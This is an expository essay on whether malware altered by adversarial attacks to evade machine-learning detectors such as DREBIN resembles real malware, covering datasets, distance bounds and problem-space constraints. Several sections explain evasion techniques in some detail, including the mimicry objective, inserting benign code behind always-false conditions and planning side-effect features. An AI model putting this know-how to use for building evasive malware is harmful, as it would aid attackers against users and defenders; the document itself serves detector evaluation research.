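# Does adversarially generated malware resemble real malware?

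## What does it mean for generated malware to resemble real malware?

Adversarially generated malware is malicious software that an automated procedure has altered so that a machine-learning detector labels it benign. Researchers make it mainly to test detectors. They apply the procedure to each program in a collection of known malware and count how many of the altered programs evade the detector. Some then retrain the detector on those programs, hoping to make it harder to evade. The count is meant to indicate how the detector would fare against criminals' malware, and the retraining is meant to improve its performance there. Both uses depend on the altered programs resembling real malware. Whether they do is an empirical question, but the answer depends a good deal on what "resemble" and "real malware" mean.

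### From program to score

Much of the research concerns Android. An Android app is a single compressed archive that contains compiled code, resources such as images and screen layouts, and a manifest, where the developer declares the app's parts and the permissions it needs. DREBIN, a detector from 2014, takes from the manifest the hardware and permissions the app requests, the names of its components, and the intents (messages through which components and other apps call on one another). It also takes network addresses and certain calls to the operating system from the disassembled code. DREBIN gives each distinct item in the training apps a position in a long list and represents an app as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each item present and a zero for each item absent. *DRMD* (2025) describes this as the standard representation in Android malware detection, and *McNdroid* (2026),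 a benchmark that follows Android malware over time, still uses it.

That string of numbers is the app's feature vector, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. The vector's length depends on which features researchers choose. The training data in *DeepTrust* (2025) yield 1,461,078 positions. *ADAPT* (2025) uses 16,978 positions for DREBIN-style features, but only 1,159 for an alternative set that merges calls of similar meaning. Two apps can therefore be identical in one feature space and far apart in another, so whether a sample is "close" to real malware depends on the features chosen.

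DREBIN scores the vector with a linear support vector machine, which adds up the weights of the features present in the app, adds a constant, and labels the app malicious if the total is above zero. Suppose (the weights are invented) that permission to send text messages counts +0.8, a call that reads the phone's identifier +0.5, the address of a popular map service −0.6, a photo-gallery screen −0.9, and the constant is −0.4. An app with only the first two features scores 0.9, so the detector labels it malicious. Adding the map address and the gallery screen lowers the score to −0.6, and the detector then labels the app benign even though it still sends text messages.

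An evasion attack automates the search for such changes. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes two places to search. If z is the program and φ extracts its features, the resulting vector is x = φ(z). A feature-space attack looks for a change δ that makes the score of x + δ as benign as possible, subject to rules about which features may change (a common rule allows additions but no removals). Its output is a list of numbers. A problem-space attack works on the program file itself, looking for a transformation T that gives the altered program's vector, φ(T(z)), a benign score. Its output is a file that one could try to install.

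There is no general way to turn a feature vector back into a file. Many different programs can share one vector, and some vectors match no program. This problem also arises outside Android. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, point out that changing a single byte in an executable's code section can leave it with bad instructions, whereas an image with a changed pixel is still an image. They conclude that an evasive working program poses an immediate threat, but an evasive feature vector does not. Even so, much of the published work produces only feature vectors.

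### Four claims inside one assumption

Let P be the distribution of feature vectors for ordinary malware, meaning malware that the attack under study did not produce, and let Q be the distribution for the generated samples. In the strict sense, the assumption that generated malware resembles real malware means that Q is close to P. An observer who knew both distributions and was given one vector from either could do little better than guess which one it came from. Statistical tests exist for this kind of claim. But people who call generated samples realistic often mean something else, and there are at least four other things they could mean.

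One meaning of resemblance is that each sample stays close to the malware it came from. The idea comes from image research, where a small enough change is invisible. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, a 2019 paper, applies it to DREBIN's features by counting how many differ between the original and the altered sample. (The largest change to any single feature, a common measure for images, is useless here because the features are ones and zeros, so it equals 1 as soon as anything changes.) The count is easy to verify, but it treats all changes alike. Adding a permission requested by half of all malware counts as one change, and so does adding a permission that no malware has ever combined with the rest of that app's features. A sample can therefore be one change away from its original and still be unlike any ordinary malware. Pierazzi and colleagues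 also argue that a cap on the number of changed features matters less once the attack has to produce real programs, since nobody inspects the feature vector by eye.

In the strict sense, generated malware resembles real malware if the samples as a group follow the same distribution. *Adversarial Patterns* (2022) describes an attack in which a generative network learns to mimic the distribution of malware while a second model, standing in for the detector, steers its output. Training a network to mimic the distribution does not guarantee that it will succeed. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (2017) noted that, after several rounds, samples from an older, gradient-based method followed a distribution "quite different" from that of the training set. A group can also fail to match the distribution of malware even when each sample is realistic, as would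 a thousand copies of one ordinary trojan.

A human analyst can also judge resemblance. Pierazzi and colleagues call a generated program plausible if it looks to a person like a valid member of the data distribution. Their test is a person's judgement of one program at a time rather than a comparison of distributions, and their standard is a real, functioning Android app. An app could pass for normal software, which is presumably what its maker wants, without looking much like other malware.

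The last possible meaning is that the samples could occur in the wild. This requires that someone could build the program, that it would install, run and do its harm, and that someone would have a reason to spread it. Past malware is a poor guide to whether a sample meets these conditions. Every new malware family is missing from the record until it appears, so being atypical does not rule a sample out. A feature vector can also be typical of malware even though no working program produces it.

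So evidence for one claim may not support the others, and which claim matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. An estimate of how much of today's malware a detector misses depends on the group claim. A warning about what a determined attacker might do next can be sound without it, but the generated programs do have to work.

### Which real malware?

Researchers make all of these comparisons between generated samples and "ordinary malware" using datasets that other researchers assembled by their own rules. Nobody has a random sample of the world's malware, so we don't know exactly what ordinary malware is like.

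For Android, the main source is AndroZoo, a growing collection of apps. According to *Datasets of Android Applications* (2018), its makers wrote crawlers for several app stores, added apps from peer-to-peer torrents and an earlier malware collection, and scanned every app with VirusTotal, a service that ran some 60 security products on each file. The mix of apps depends on what the crawlers could reach. *Eight Years of Rider Measurement in the Android Malware Ecosystem* (2018) reports that AndroZoo held over 5.7 million apps at the time, 73% of them from Google Play and 13% from the Chinese store Anzhi, and that vendors had flagged over a quarter of all the apps as malicious.

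A report from one vendor is weak evidence, so dataset builders set a threshold for how many engines must flag an app before they label it malware. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets from AndroZoo, APG and ELSA. In both, an app is benign if no engine flags it, but their thresholds for malware differ, and the dataset that Pierazzi's group built uses a third threshold.

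| Dataset | Dates of the apps | Counted as malware | Number of apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues | 2017–2018 | 4 or more detections | 170,257, of which 17,625 malware |
| APG, in Scano and colleagues | 2014–2018 | more than 4 detections | 151,637 |
| ELSA, in Scano and colleagues | 2017–2022 | more than 10 detections | 81,250 |

An app that seven engines flag is real malware in APG but meets neither definition in ELSA. ELSA's higher threshold gives cleaner labels but excludes ambiguous cases. Hand labelling would avoid the threshold, but it is rare. Of the five popular Android datasets that *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) examines, only one, with 1,260 malicious apps from 2010 and 2011, relied on it throughout. A deeper problem is that, whatever the threshold, malware that no engine recognises enters the dataset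 as benign software or not at all. The malware that best evades detection is therefore missing from the reference against which researchers judge evasive samples.

Dataset composition is also uneven. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) lists Android datasets that range from only malware, to 32,000 malicious and 32,000 benign apps, to 10,200 malicious and 89,853 benign apps. Within the malware, a few families can dominate. *Addressing malware family concept drift with triplet autoencoder* (2025) keeps eight families from the original DREBIN collection of 5,560 malicious apps, ranging from 925 samples of FakeInstaller to 132 of FakeDoc. A generated set with equal numbers from each family would differ from that reference even if no features were altered. Duplicates distort the proportions further, so *ADAPT* removes them from two standard datasets before using them.

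The attack experiments then narrow the pool again. Pierazzi and colleagues had 5,952 malicious apps in their test set but altered only those that the detector already caught, which left 5,330 for DREBIN and 4,108 for Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weight more evenly over the features. Scano and colleagues likewise draw 100 detected apps for each experiment, and they leave out packed apps (whose real code stays compressed or encrypted until they run) to reduce crashes unrelated to the attack. Both choices are sensible for measuring an attack, since a sample that the detector already missed can't show that the attack evades it. But they mean that the generated samples descend from a selected part of the malware. For Sec-SVM, this selection removed 31% of the test malware, so comparing the generated samples with the whole test set would mix the effect of the attack with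 the effect of the selection.

Finally, real malware changes over time. Malware authors abandon old families and write new ones, and detectors lose accuracy as a result. Researchers call this concept drift, and many now account for it by training on earlier apps and testing on later ones. *DRMD*, for example, trains on the first year of each dataset and tests on the years after. Pierazzi and colleagues instead split their apps at random. They argued that with a split by date, they could not have told whether a sample evaded detection because of their attack or because malware had changed. The reasoning is sound, but it limits the comparison to one period. A generated sample that looks unusual beside the malware of 2018 might look ordinary beside that of 2020. Pierazzi and colleagues say that the relation between adversarial change and natural drift is unknown.

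### Two collections of real malware that disagree

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurement of how much the choice of reference can matter, and it involves no evasion attack. The paper studies Windows detectors that work on a program's behaviour. Their input is a trace, a record of the files, processes and registry entries that a program touches while it runs. Researchers normally get traces by running programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine with recording tools. A deployed detector has to work from traces on users' own computers, known as endpoints.

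The endpoint data came from an antivirus vendor whose software had recorded about a million traces on customers' machines in over 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces cover roughly 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs. The vendor's earlier checks had reached no verdict on any of these programs, and the malicious ones had caused actual infections. For comparison, the team gathered traces from two commercial sandboxes of about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs, which they chose from public collections and the same period. They trained three kinds of model on programs first seen before 1 April 2018 and tested the models on later programs, setting the alarm threshold so that 1% of benign programs would trigger it. The best results were approximately as follows:

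| Training traces | Test traces | Malware detected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | 95% | 5% |
| Sandbox | Endpoint | 17% | 83% |
| Endpoint | Endpoint | 49% | 51% |

Part of the gap comes from differences in the programs tested. Behavioural detectors on endpoints see only what remains after earlier checks, which take less computation, have removed the easy cases. Malware that fits no known family made up 23.8% of the endpoint test malware and 4.8% of the sandbox test malware. When Kaya and colleagues resampled the sandbox test set to match the mix of families on endpoints, detection fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, although the traces still came from the same sandbox. Label thresholds also affect the measured detection rate. Many studies remove programs that between one and 19 engines flag, and doing so raised detection in the endpoint-to-endpoint test from 49.5% to 66.9%.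 Those programs, whose labels are uncertain, made up over a quarter of the programs that the endpoint detectors faced.

The rest has to do with where the programs ran. The average distance between traces of the WannaCry ransomware was 0.16 within one sandbox, 0.44 between users' machines, and 0.67 between that sandbox and users' machines. The models also learned patterns from sandboxes that do not hold on users' machines. One file name appeared in 9% of the programs in one sandbox, all of them malicious, apparently because of software the sandbox's operator had installed. On users' machines it was rare and never a sign of malware. Models also came to treat very short traces as suspicious, because some malware stops early when it detects a sandbox.

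The team also applied a drift detector, a tool that flags inputs unlike the training data, and tuned it to reject 10% of the sandbox test traces. It rejected 53% of the malware traces from endpoints. These traces came from unaltered malware that had infected real computers, yet more than half of them differed from the data in a public collection by this measure. Kaya (2023), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings*, had already connected this to attack research, noting that malware writers gain an advantage over these detectors without deliberately perturbing anything.

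The study is limited to 900 malicious programs from one vendor's customers in 2018, and its traces lack network activity. The team also picked its best models by their test results, which, if anything, inflates the detection rates. More endpoint data would help somewhat, since detection rose from 35% to 41% to 46% as the team trained on a quarter, half and all of it. But at five or six points per doubling, it would take about nine more doublings to reach the sandbox figure, and the authors doubt that data alone would close the gap.

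The numbers do not apply to a detector like DREBIN, which never runs the app and so cannot be misled by a sandbox. The selection of programs may still be a problem, because as far as Kaya and colleagues know, researchers do not limit tests of static detectors to the programs that blocklists and signatures leave unresolved. A static detector's reference malware may therefore include many samples that it would never have to judge in actual use.

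## Can a sample evade a good detector and still be typical of malware?

If a detector catches nearly all ordinary malware but misses nearly all generated samples, the two groups cannot have the same distribution. The detection rates give an easily calculated lower limit on the distance between the two distributions, but this limit is much less informative about individual samples. An evasive sample may differ only slightly from ordinary malware, or it may closely resemble the ordinary malware that the detector already misses.

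### A lower limit on the distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With P for ordinary malware and Q for generated samples, as before,

TV(P, Q) = max over all sets S of |Q(S) − P(S)|.

Let S be the set of feature vectors that the detector labels benign. Its probability under P is the miss rate, m. Its probability under Q is the share of generated samples that evade the detector, s. The maximum over all sets is at least as large as the gap for this one, so

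TV(P, Q) ≥ s − m.

This inequality follows directly from the definition and is not a finding of malware research. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses the same inequality for telling AI-written text from human text. A detector can catch 90% of AI text with 1% false alarms only if the total variation distance between the two kinds of text is at least 0.89.

If a detector misses 5% of ordinary malware and 95% of generated samples, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.90. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) gives an equivalent definition of this distance as the share of pairs that differ when generated samples are paired with ordinary ones so that as many pairs as possible match exactly. At a distance of at least 0.90, at most one generated sample in ten has an exact match.

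Recent attacks reach success rates in this range. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, altered Windows malware to evade the EMBER malware classifier. Their evasion rates were 98.35% for a set of 44,347 samples and 92.20% for a set of 33,596. Assuming the classifier misses 5% of ordinary malware, the distances between these sets and ordinary malware are at least 0.93 and 0.87.

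The limit depends heavily on the miss rate, and therefore on the reference malware. Kaya's team measured miss rates of 5%, 51% and 83% for behavioural detectors, depending on where the training and test traces came from. An attack with 95% success would imply distances of at least 0.90, 0.44 and 0.12 respectively. In the last case, the detector misses so much malware that evading it gives almost no information about whether a sample is unusual.

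The lower limit on the distance also depends on which malware researchers use as the reference. If the reference contains only malware that the detector catches, m is zero by construction. Pierazzi and colleagues altered only detected apps, and every app that their tool altered without crashing evaded the detector. The generated apps are therefore at a total variation distance of exactly 1, the largest possible value, from the detected apps. If the reference is instead all the malware in the test set, of which DREBIN missed about 10% and Sec-SVM 31%, the lower limits are about 0.90 for DREBIN and 0.69 for Sec-SVM.

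A low success rate does not show that samples are typical. If the detector catches every generated sample, s is zero and the inequality gives no information. The samples might be ordinary malware, or bizarre in a way the detector happens to recognise.

### A large distance can come from a small move

Total variation distance depends only on how much two distributions overlap and ignores how far apart their values are. Suppose every ordinary malicious program scores exactly 0.1 above the detector's threshold, and an attack lowers each score by 0.11. The generated samples then all score 0.01 below the threshold. The two sets of scores don't overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1, even though each score moved by only 0.11.

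The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, which here is 0.11. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) gives a geometric example with two parallel lines. As one line approaches the other, the Wasserstein distance shrinks towards zero, but the total variation distance stays at 1 until the lines coincide. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) makes the general point that two distributions can be close in Wasserstein distance but far apart in total variation.

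When features are ones and zeros, the smallest possible change is one whole feature. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) proves that, if distance means the number of features that differ, the Wasserstein distance is at least the total variation distance and at most the total variation distance times the number of features. Pierazzi's team kept 10,000 features, and with that many, a total variation distance of 0.90 is compatible with an average difference of about one feature or of 9,000.

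An experiment with real PDF files shows that malware altered to evade a detector can be far from ordinary malware in total variation distance but close to it in Wasserstein distance. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first published at a conference in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) trained detectors on counts of about 100 keywords that describe a PDF file's structure. They used 500 malicious and 500 benign files, and their attack could add keywords but not remove them. The detectors labelled almost all the unaltered test files correctly. With the threshold set to flag 0.5% of benign files, a linear detector missed nearly all the malicious files after five to ten keywords were added to each. The total variation distance between the altered files and ordinary malicious PDFs was therefore close to 1, while the Wasserstein distance was at most about ten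 keywords. These detectors are old and simple, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Neither distance is easy to estimate. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* says it is extremely challenging to estimate the true total variation distance between text distributions from a finite sample, and feature vectors with thousands of positions pose the same difficulty. The limit s − m avoids this problem because it uses only two error rates. Studies that compare samples directly tend to need a measure that is easier to estimate, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is calculated from average similarities between pairs of samples.

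### Resembling the malware that the detector misses

A detector might catch all malware except one family, which makes up 5% of ordinary malware. An attack that turned every program into a convincing member of that family would always succeed. The total variation distance between the attack's output and ordinary malware would be 0.95, exactly the lower limit. Yet each generated sample would be typical of a real family. The samples would be unusual only as a group, because they would all belong to that one family.

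A sample can evade a good detector and still be typical of some malware, though it can't belong to the large majority that the detector catches. The small size of the missed group doesn't make its members odd. A family that accounts for 5% of malware may consist of near-identical copies, in which case each of its feature vectors is more common than those of a larger but more varied family.

Experiments outside malware give mixed evidence on whether evasive samples fall in such well-populated places. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) reviews a hypothesis that inputs which fool a classifier must have low probability under the data distribution. In one experiment that contradicts it, a classifier had to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. The attack could move a point only along its sphere, where the data lie, and still found errors.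 In an experiment that supports the hypothesis, a model of handwritten digits detected targeted attacks by their low probability. Both results can hold because errors can exist among common inputs even if a particular kind of attack tends to find uncommon ones.

The natural test would be to compare evasive samples with ordinary malware that the same detector misses. Pierazzi's team had 622 malware apps that DREBIN missed and 1,844 that Sec-SVM missed. But to check whether its evasive apps looked normal, the team compared their size and other statistics with those of benign apps, which doesn't test whether they are typical of malware.

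### What an ideal detector would let through

One might suspect that all this depends on flaws in particular detectors. Consider instead an ideal detector, which knows exactly how likely each feature vector is among malware, P(x), and among benign programs, B(x). It also knows the share of programs that are malware, p. If a missed malicious program and a false alarm cost the same, the detector makes the fewest errors by choosing the more probable label for each vector. Statisticians call this a Bayes classifier, and *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) defines it formally in these terms. It labels x benign when

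(1 − p) · B(x) ≥ p · P(x), or equivalently B(x) / P(x) ≥ p / (1 − p).

An evading sample must therefore be at least p/(1 − p) times as likely among benign programs as among malware. This ratio depends on how common malware is. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) collects estimates of how common it is on Android and settles on 10% for its own dataset. The paper also notes that malware is the majority in Windows-style "binary download events", so the last row of the table uses an invented figure above 50%.

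| Share of malware, p | Basis | Lowest ratio B(x)/P(x) for evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Industry estimate for Android | 0.06 |
| 10% | Kan and colleagues' dataset | 0.11 |
| 16.3% | AndroZoo in 2023 | 0.19 |
| 50% | Balanced dataset | 1.00 |
| 80% | Invented | 4.00 |

When 10% of programs are malicious, a feature vector that is nine times as likely among malware as among benign programs can still evade the ideal detector. Benign programs outnumber malicious ones nine to one, so a program with this vector is equally likely to be benign or malicious. A sample can therefore evade the detector while being more typical of malware than of benign software, as long as enough benign programs share its features. If missed infections and false alarms are equally bad, an evasive vector must be at least 0.11 times as likely among benign programs as among malware. This minimum rises in proportion to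 how much worse a missed infection is than a false alarm, reaching 1.1 when it is ten times as bad.

The argument assumes that the vector occurs among real programs. Where both P(x) and B(x) are zero, the ratio is undefined and the ideal detector can give either label without making more errors on real data. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, when each input has one correct label, an ideal classifier has no adversarial examples if the data cover every possible input, but can have them in any gaps the data leave. For Android feature vectors with a million positions, these gaps are enormous, because almost every combination of ones and zeros matches no existing app. Real detectors also make mistakes where data are plentiful, so an attack on them can succeed either there or in the gaps.

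### Why being different doesn't mean being caught

A total variation distance of 0.90 would make generated samples easy to spot if the defender received only malware and had to sort it into generated and ordinary. In practice, most of what the defender receives is benign, so the distance alone does not make generated samples easy to spot.

In an invented example, a detector scans 10,000 apps, of which 9,000 are benign, 900 are ordinary malware and 100 are generated malware samples. It flags 1% of the benign apps, 95% of the ordinary malware and 5% of the generated samples. The 9,050 apps it labels benign consist of 8,910 benign apps, 45 ordinary malicious apps and 95 generated ones. Among the malware alone, a benign label is a strong sign that a sample is generated, but in the full collection only about 1% of the apps with that label are generated. The defender can hardly investigate all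 9,050.

To find the 95, the defender needs features that separate them from benign apps, so detection depends on the distance between Q and B. If those two distributions were identical, any detector using the same features would flag equal shares of both. For distributions that partly overlap, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* shows that a detector's AUROC is at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between them. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive example (here a generated sample) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. At a distance of 0.2, the limit is 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

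Small differences become more useful if the defender can examine several samples from one source together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance between two different sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. An app store that suspected a developer account might therefore judge all of that account's apps together, though this wouldn't be possible for someone with a single file of unknown origin.

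A generated sample may also differ from both benign programs and ordinary malware. A drift detector may flag such a sample even if the original detector labels it benign. An attacker who expects this has a reason to make the sample resemble a known group, but the safest group to resemble is benign software rather than malware.

### The mimicry attack

Biggio and colleagues built this preference into an attack. A basic attack searches for the feature vector x with the lowest malicious score, within a maximum distance of the original malware. Their version also rewards x for lying where benign samples are dense:

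minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here ĝ is the attacker's estimate of the detector's score, with higher values more malicious, and x⁰ is the original malware. The sum runs over n benign samples xᵢ. The function k decreases as x moves away from a benign sample, and h sets how quickly. The weight λ sets how much closeness to benign samples counts, and λ = 0 gives the basic attack.

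The extra term is included because a detector's scores are unreliable where it had little training data. Following the score alone can lead the search into regions that contain almost no real samples. Training did little to constrain the detector there, so its score may be flat, which gives the search no direction, or may differ from the attacker's estimate. An attacker who knows the detector only through a substitute model can't be confident that a sample from such a region will evade the real detector. In regions full of benign samples, both models are more likely to give a benign label.

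The group first demonstrated the effect on images of handwritten digits, changing a "3" until a classifier took it for a "7". Without the extra term, the altered image fooled the classifier but only weakly resembled a 7. With the term, it looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. On PDF files, where the term made malicious samples imitate benign ones, the results depended on the detector. The term made attacks on linear detectors less successful for a given number of changes, because it led them along a less direct path. It helped against neural networks and some other non-linear detectors, where the basic attack often stalled in regions where the detector's score was flat.

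Neither version of the attack is designed to match the distribution of malware. The samples are tied to malware by the starting point and by the cap on the number of changes, which represents the attacker's effort. Evading a detector can conflict directly with resembling malware, because samples that imitate benign programs more closely are less representative of malware as a group. If a detector misses 5% of malware and falsely flags 1% of benign software, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.94. By the triangle inequality, generated samples within 0.1 of benign software would then be at least 0.84 from ordinary malware.

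Later Android attacks pursue a similar goal by different means. Pierazzi and colleagues insert code from benign apps into malware. Their stronger setting aims for a score as benign as those of many genuine benign apps, which they compare to mimicry. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes fragments taken from real applications as "realizable and plausible by construction". That is reasonable for the fragments, but it doesn't establish that malware with several of them added has a combination of features typical of either class. The result may instead be a mix of the two, like the digit that was part 3 and part 7.

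A detector can make such mixtures harder to use. Biggio and colleagues suggest drawing a tighter boundary around benign data, so that the detector no longer labels sparsely populated regions benign by default. Attackers would then have to imitate benign programs more closely, which may be impossible when the file must still contain a working exploit. Biggio and colleagues expect the tighter boundary to cause more false alarms, since unusual benign programs would also fall outside it.

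### If the attack becomes common

So far P has stayed fixed, but criminals who adopt an attack add its output to the malware in circulation. Suppose a share a of that malware now comes from the attack and the rest is as before. The new distribution is (1 − a)P + aQ, and its distance from the generated samples is (1 − a) times the old one. With the earlier miss rate of 5% and success rate of 95%, the detector's miss rate on the new mixture and the lower limit on the distance change as follows:

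| Share of malware from the attack | Miss rate on all malware | Lower limit on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.09 |

The generated samples are the same in every row. They become typical because there are more of them, which is also why the detector stops being good. Biggio and colleagues point out more generally that security data do not come from a fixed distribution, because adversaries change the data to avoid detection. In their example, spammers disguise common spam words and insert words associated with legitimate email. Emails altered this way are no longer atypical of spam, though they may once have been.

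Malware datasets may be slow to show such a change, since their labels depend on antivirus engines that the new samples may also evade.

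## What must hold for a generated sample to be a realistic program?

Comparing distributions of feature vectors doesn't show whether a given vector belongs to any program that works and still does harm. Pierazzi and colleagues list the conditions such a program must meet. Most concern whether the program works, but one, plausibility, concerns how it looks to a person, and researchers disagree about whether plausibility should be a condition.

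### From a feature vector back to a program

The inverse feature-mapping problem is to find a program whose features match a chosen vector. The equivalent problem for images causes little trouble, because an image classifier computes its internal features from pixel values by smooth functions. An attacker can't invert those functions, but can calculate how a small change to each pixel would move the score, and then change the pixels accordingly. This doesn't work with DREBIN's features, because an app either contains a given call or doesn't. Pierazzi and colleagues treat the feature mapping φ for software in general as neither invertible nor differentiable, so an attacker has to search among actual changes to the program.

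Some vectors match no program because their features contradict each other. Suppose a detector records how many permissions an app requests and whether it requests internet access. A vector with zero permissions and a one for internet access describes an impossible app. Other vectors match programs that no longer do what the malware did. Changing the "may send text messages" feature from one to zero gives a valid app, but a trojan that made money by sending text messages would then be harmless.

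A vector can also leave out information that the attacker needs. Park and Yener give the example of detectors that look for n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive bytes or instructions. An attacker can add a missing n-gram to a program in several ways, some of which break the program's logic, but the vector is the same for all of them.

The rules that Pierazzi and colleagues call Ω, which limit feature-space attacks, are meant to prevent these problems. Researchers can write the rules by hand or learn them from data, but some requirements involve properties that the feature vector doesn't record. For example, an attacker might want to keep a program about as large as benign ones, but DREBIN has no feature for size.

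### Four requirements

Pierazzi and colleagues state their requirements for the program itself. They ask which changes the attacker can make, what behaviour the program must keep, which cleaning steps the changes must withstand, and whether the result looks real.

The available transformations are the additions, removals and modifications that the attacker's tool can make automatically. The team's tool only adds code taken from benign apps, so that the malicious code stays unchanged. They say that moving malicious code into a benign app would also work, but would require a dataset that marks which lines are malicious. These are limits of a research tool, whereas a criminal who wrote the malware has its source code, which Park and Yener note makes some changes much easier.

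The altered program must also preserve the semantics of the original, meaning that it behaves the same way. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence by a set of tests that both programs must pass with the same result. This guarantees only the behaviour that the tests check. If the only test is whether an app starts, an app that starts but no longer steals anything will pass. To preserve behaviour in their own attack, they relied mainly on placing the added code behind conditions that are always false, so that it should never run. Scano and colleagues later found that this did not always preserve behaviour. Code that never runs can mislead a detector that reads the file, but in principle it does not change the trace that a behavioural detector analyses.

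Robustness to preprocessing means that the changes survive any cleaning a defender does before running the detector. A defender might, for example, delete code that can never run or permissions that the app doesn't use. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an attack by Grosse and colleagues (2017) because it adds single lines to the manifest that such cleaning could remove. Scano and colleagues object that no machine-learning malware detector yet does this cleaning, and that finding unreachable code reliably is harder than its proponents suggest. Both sides may be right, because an attack that depends on the absence of cleaning works today but would be among the first to fail if defenders improved their systems.

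Plausibility, or looking real to a person, is formally a set of tests, typically manual, that the program must pass.

With these pieces, the attack becomes a constrained optimisation problem. Let z be the original malware and let f be the detector's score, with values below zero meaning benign. The attacker looks for a sequence of available transformations T that minimises

f(φ(T(z)))

subject to three conditions:

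- τ(T(z)) = τ(z) for every test of behaviour τ;
- π(T(z)) = 1 for every test of plausibility π, where 1 means a pass;
- A(T(z)) = T(z) for every cleaning step A.

The last condition is stricter than the idea behind it, because a cleaning step that slightly altered the file would violate the equation even if the file still evaded detection.

### Side-effect features

An attacker can add an item to a feature vector by changing a zero to a one. Adding that item to a program usually means also adding other things it needs to work, which the detector may count as features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features and write them as η. If the attacker wanted to change the vector x to x + δ, the resulting program has the vector x + δ + η.

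The invented app from the first section shows how this can ruin an attack. The app has permission to send text messages and reads the phone's identifier, and the attacker wants to add a map address and a photo-gallery screen. Suppose the gallery works only if the app also has permission to read storage and contains a call that lists files, and both are more common in malware than in benign apps.

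| Feature | Weight | Original, x | Intended, x + δ | Actual, x + δ + η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to send text messages | +0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Call that reads the phone's identifier | +0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Map address | −0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Photo-gallery screen | −0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Permission to read storage | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Call that lists files | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score, with the constant of −0.4** | | **0.9** | **−0.6** | **0.1** |

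The intended feature vector evades the detector, but the program is still detected because the added code has side effects on other features. With different detector weights, these side effects could have helped the attacker. They can also vary between apps, so adding the same code to two malicious apps may change different features in each. For a margin of safety, an attacker can aim for a score well below zero, but this requires more changes.

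Pierazzi and colleagues estimated side effects in advance by placing each piece of benign code in a nearly empty app and recording which features appeared. They discarded pieces that, overall, made the app look more malicious, which can happen even with code from benign apps.

These estimates missed many of the changes. When Scano and colleagues ran a repaired version of the attack on 100 apps, the estimates averaged 5.0 changed features to evade DREBIN and 13.3 to evade Sec-SVM. The finished apps differed from the originals in an average of 20.7 and 26.6 features, respectively. The estimates therefore left out about three-quarters of the changes in the DREBIN case and half in the Sec-SVM case. The extra changes came from supporting code that the transplant tool added automatically. In one example, inserting a single web address also brought in a class for telephone functions and a call for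 setting up network requests.

Attacks can avoid side effects on this scale. The one that Scano and colleagues built needed to alter only 1.0 feature on average for DREBIN and 6.2 for Sec-SVM, the same as a pure feature-space attack, which has no side effects. They achieved this partly by listing in advance which features each available change would add or remove, then choosing changes by their total effect. Simple text matching was enough to make this list for DREBIN, whose features are mostly names that appear in the file, although Pierazzi and colleagues had thought such a calculation generally infeasible. This may be harder for detectors with more complicated features, and Scano and colleagues recommend the method only where one can estimate the list reliably.

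A sample with fewer side effects is not necessarily more realistic. Copying a whole photo gallery from a benign app also brings in its storage permission, but real apps have both, so the combination may be more natural. Inserting only a web address alters fewer features of the original malware, but the app may never use that address. We can't determine from either the number of altered features or how natural the combination is which sample has more in common with ordinary malware.

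### What the two theorems establish

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a program (a problem-space attack) can exist only if an attack on its feature vector (a feature-space attack) does. If a valid program evades the detector, its feature vector is itself a successful feature-space attack. Researchers can therefore quickly check for an evading vector before they try to build a program.

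The proof assumes that the rules for vectors, Ω, permit everything a valid program could do. In practice, rules are often stricter than that. Grosse and colleagues, for example, allowed at most 20 changed features. If a search under that limit found no evading vector, a program that differed from the original in 30 features might still evade the detector. Failing to find a feature-space attack is therefore evidence of robustness only if the rules were no tighter than the attacker's real constraints.

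Under the other theorem, a problem-space attack exists if an evading feature vector exists and the attacker knows how to produce a valid program for every change that Ω allows. The proof builds the program by changing the features one at a time. Images come close to meeting the second condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, but programs generally don't, since changing one feature tends to change others.

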